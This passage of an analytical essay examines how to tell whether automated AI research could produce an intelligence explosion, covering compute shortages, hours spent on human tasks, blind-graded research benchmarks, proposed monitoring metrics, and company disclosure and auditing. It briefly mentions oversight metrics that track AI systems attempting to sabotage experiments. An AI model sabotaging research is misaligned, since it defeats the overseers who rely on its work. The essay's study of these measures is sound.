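### When the supply of compute slows

Any period when a company's compute grows unusually slowly is a natural test of whether software progress can accelerate by itself. The explosion view predicts that software progress will still speed up once AI does nearly all the research. The compute version of the fizzle view predicts a slowdown. On the Amdahl view, a chip shortage shouldn't matter much while the speed of human work limits progress.

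Researchers need to measure software progress separately from overall AI progress, because slower growth in compute could hide faster progress in software. Suppose software and compute have each contributed half of AI progress. If compute stops growing, overall progress falls by half even if software keeps improving at the same rate. Software progress would have to double to keep the overall pace unchanged.

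They also need to know how much compute goes to experiments, because a company short of new chips could keep increasing that amount by moving old chips from customers to researchers. The shortage might also come from a fall in revenue that forced the company to lay off researchers, and then slower progress would have two causes. Any effect on progress would also be delayed, since this year's models partly reflect last year's experiments.

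Outsiders can attempt this with public models and estimates of compute, but many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill suggest comparing companies, which doesn't require waiting for a shortage. Researchers could check whether software advances come mainly from the companies with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they work. This comparison is cheap, but its results are hard to interpret because companies with little compute can copy ideas that others paid to test, and talented people tend to join companies with a lot of compute.

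### What happens to the work left for people

Suppose that in January a research team spends 1,000 hours on tasks that AI can't do. By the following January, AI can do tasks that used to take 600 of those hours. If the team now spends 400 hours on tasks that AI can't do, human work is shrinking, as the explosion view predicts. If it still spends 1,000 hours, all on the remaining old tasks, it fits the Amdahl view's description. If it spends 600 of the 1,000 hours on tasks that nobody did a year earlier, the expanding-pie view looks right.

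One year of data wouldn't be enough, because new human tasks could also appear early in an intelligence explosion. A company should therefore record how long people keep each new task before AI takes it over. If people keep tasks that first appeared in 2026 for 14 months on average, and those from 2027 for only five, they are running out of work to move to. If the expanding-pie view is right, these periods should stay long, or new tasks should appear faster as the periods shorten.

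Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose collecting the hours with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. The software would miss time people spend thinking away from their desks, which may be a large part of research judgement, and employees might object to it on privacy grounds. It can also be unclear whether a task is new or has only been renamed. For example, "reviewing an agent's plan for an experiment" might be a new task or another name for the old task of designing experiments. If people classify it differently, the result will depend on who fills in the form.

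People may work some of these hours only because a company keeps them in the process for safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want companies to list what AI systems may do without human approval. Comparing that list with the hours would show which tasks people still do because AI can't do them and which they do because of a rule.

### Enough research questions to see a trend

InnovationEval and the NeurIPS projects tested research judgement, but on only three research problems in total. A useful series would give every new model the same kind of open question and have experts grade the resulting papers without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. Suppose experts accept 10% of one model's papers and 30% of its successor's. By the usual statistical standards, about 60 papers from each model would give a good chance of detecting that difference. At $3,000 of AI use per paper,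 the amount each NeurIPS project had, this comes to $180,000 per model before paying for chips, and finding enough of the graders' time would be harder than finding the money.

The questions also have to be realistic and new. Toner and colleagues point out that realistic tests need things like codebases, datasets and records of past experiments. These are either private or public, and models may have trained on the public ones. AI companies' unpublished experiments already give them hundreds of private questions with known answers. A company could keep some of these out of its training data and let an outside group run the test. Agents would start from what the company knew at the time and choose the next experiments. Graders would compare the results with what the company's researchers had found.

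This would measure judgement much better than tasks where the goal is to raise a score. The explosion view predicts that agents will soon match the researchers, and the Amdahl view predicts that they won't. A gradual rise in the agents' performance would fit either view for a while, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how fast a rise would support the explosion view.

### What the monitoring schemes would settle

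Experiments like these give occasional answers, but several groups have also proposed measures that companies could report regularly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues have the most detailed scheme, with 14 metrics and notes on how hard each is to collect and what might distort it. Four of the metrics concern only oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. These matter for safety, but we can't use them to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Toner and colleagues' list overlaps with the other ten.

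The table sorts some of the proposed measures by whether the main positions predict different results.

| Measure | What it could help to decide | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code or tasks | Little, because every view predicts a rise | Easier tasks, more low-value code |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | Little | Novelty, rising expectations |
| Scores on engineering benchmarks | Little | Test questions leaking into training data |
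| AI alone compared with AI and people together | Whether people still add anything | The people's skill, the rules for working together |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Whether software progress keeps speeding up | Growth in training compute |
| Compute for agents, experiments and training | How strong the software loop is | Customer demand, more efficient models |
| Researchers' hours by task | Whether new human work replaces the old | A change in company priorities |

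The measurements in the first three rows mainly track adoption. They are the easiest to collect, so companies publish them most. OpenAI's threshold for "High" self-improvement capability has a similar weakness, because all the main positions allow for models that meet it. A model meets it by helping as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

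Toner and colleagues mark the indicators that seem especially feasible or especially valuable. They give both marks to researchers' impressions and to measurements of the pace of research progress. They give neither mark to the division of R&D spending or the appearance of new human tasks, although these two would separate the positions better than impressions would. Impressions are quick to gather and could give an early warning, but METR's trials showed how unreliable they can be.

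Toner and colleagues also suggest arranging benchmarks as a ladder, rising from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy, and timing how long AI takes to climb each rung. A long delay before AI reaches the ideas rung would favour the Amdahl view. A steady climb would be weaker evidence, because Toner and colleagues expect little data on the top rungs until shortly before full automation. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs when they wrote.

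Epoch AI made its task inventory because the existing lists are too vague. O*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs, describes one task of computer research scientists as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost everything they do. Epoch AI rates each of its own sixty-odd tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. It calls these ratings quite subjective.

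The full set of ratings is more useful than the average, which would mostly track adoption. An average of 3 could mean that AI does large chunks of every task under close direction, or that half the tasks are at 5 and the other half at 1, which is much closer to the Amdahl view. The full ratings would be especially useful if the same tasks stayed at the bottom year after year. Epoch AI also plans to revise the task list as AI improves. To test the expanding-pie view, it would have to keep the 2026 list unchanged and record new tasks separately, because otherwise the revisions would hide the change in tasks.

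AISI is a government body, and its primer is partly about what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of automated research. AISI worries that AI could advance faster than people can measure its capabilities and test safety measures. The pace of progress matters here whatever its cause, because a government with two months to test a model instead of four has the same problem whether the speed-up came from automated research or extra chips. But AISI's definition of recursive self-improvement requires full automation, which none of the adoption measures would clearly identify.

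Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation after it has happened, and that one remaining human task could hold back progress while everything else looks automated. By Amdahl's law, raising the share of the work that AI does instantly from 95% to 99% multiplies the maximum speed by five, but a chart of AI's share would show a rise of only four percentage points.

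### Getting the data out of the companies

Most of the useful rows in the table depend on data that only the companies have. Chan, Winter and colleagues say better estimates of the returns to research effort require knowing how companies divide their spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Outsiders also can't see unreleased models or failed experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that companies already track their spending and compute closely for budgeting, so the main obstacle is their reluctance to share the figures. Compute figures in particular would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it.

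METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a partial solution. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they can't redo the analysis with their own assumptions about compute or check why METR thinks AI had replaced other causes of the speed-up by October.

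If the redacted details would help other companies go faster, publishing them could speed up the process that METR is trying to measure. Readers would have needed those details less if METR and Anthropic had published the scale, the method and the threshold before the visit, because a plain yes or no would then have been informative even with all the data redacted. A second group could also examine the same evidence under the same rules and publish its own verdict, so that readers wouldn't have to rely on METR alone.

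The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 currently require some transparency from developers, but Toner and colleagues say these rules reveal little about how automated the research is. They suggest that companies could give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public, either voluntarily or by law. They also suggest protecting employees who report dangerous but legal practices.

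Participants in their workshop disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies were already willing to share information informally. Strict rules might put lawyers in charge of what gets shared, and could lock in measures that soon go out of date. The second danger is real, since several benchmarks that seemed most informative in early 2025 are now of little use for comparing the best models.

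Chan, Padarath and colleagues favour confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide figures. Combined figures would protect trade secrets, but they could hide an explosion that started at one company. If one of five equally large companies were progressing at four times its old pace and the others hadn't changed, the industry average would be only 1.6 times the old pace. A government would need each company's figures even if it published only the combined ones.

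Governments would also have to check what companies report, because companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention or overstate it to attract investors. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring independent auditors, some of them embedded in the companies. They compare this with the American nuclear regulator, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic produced one estimate of the pace, but telling a one-time speed-up from one that compounds requires repeated measurements on the same scale. Embedded auditors could take these every few months.
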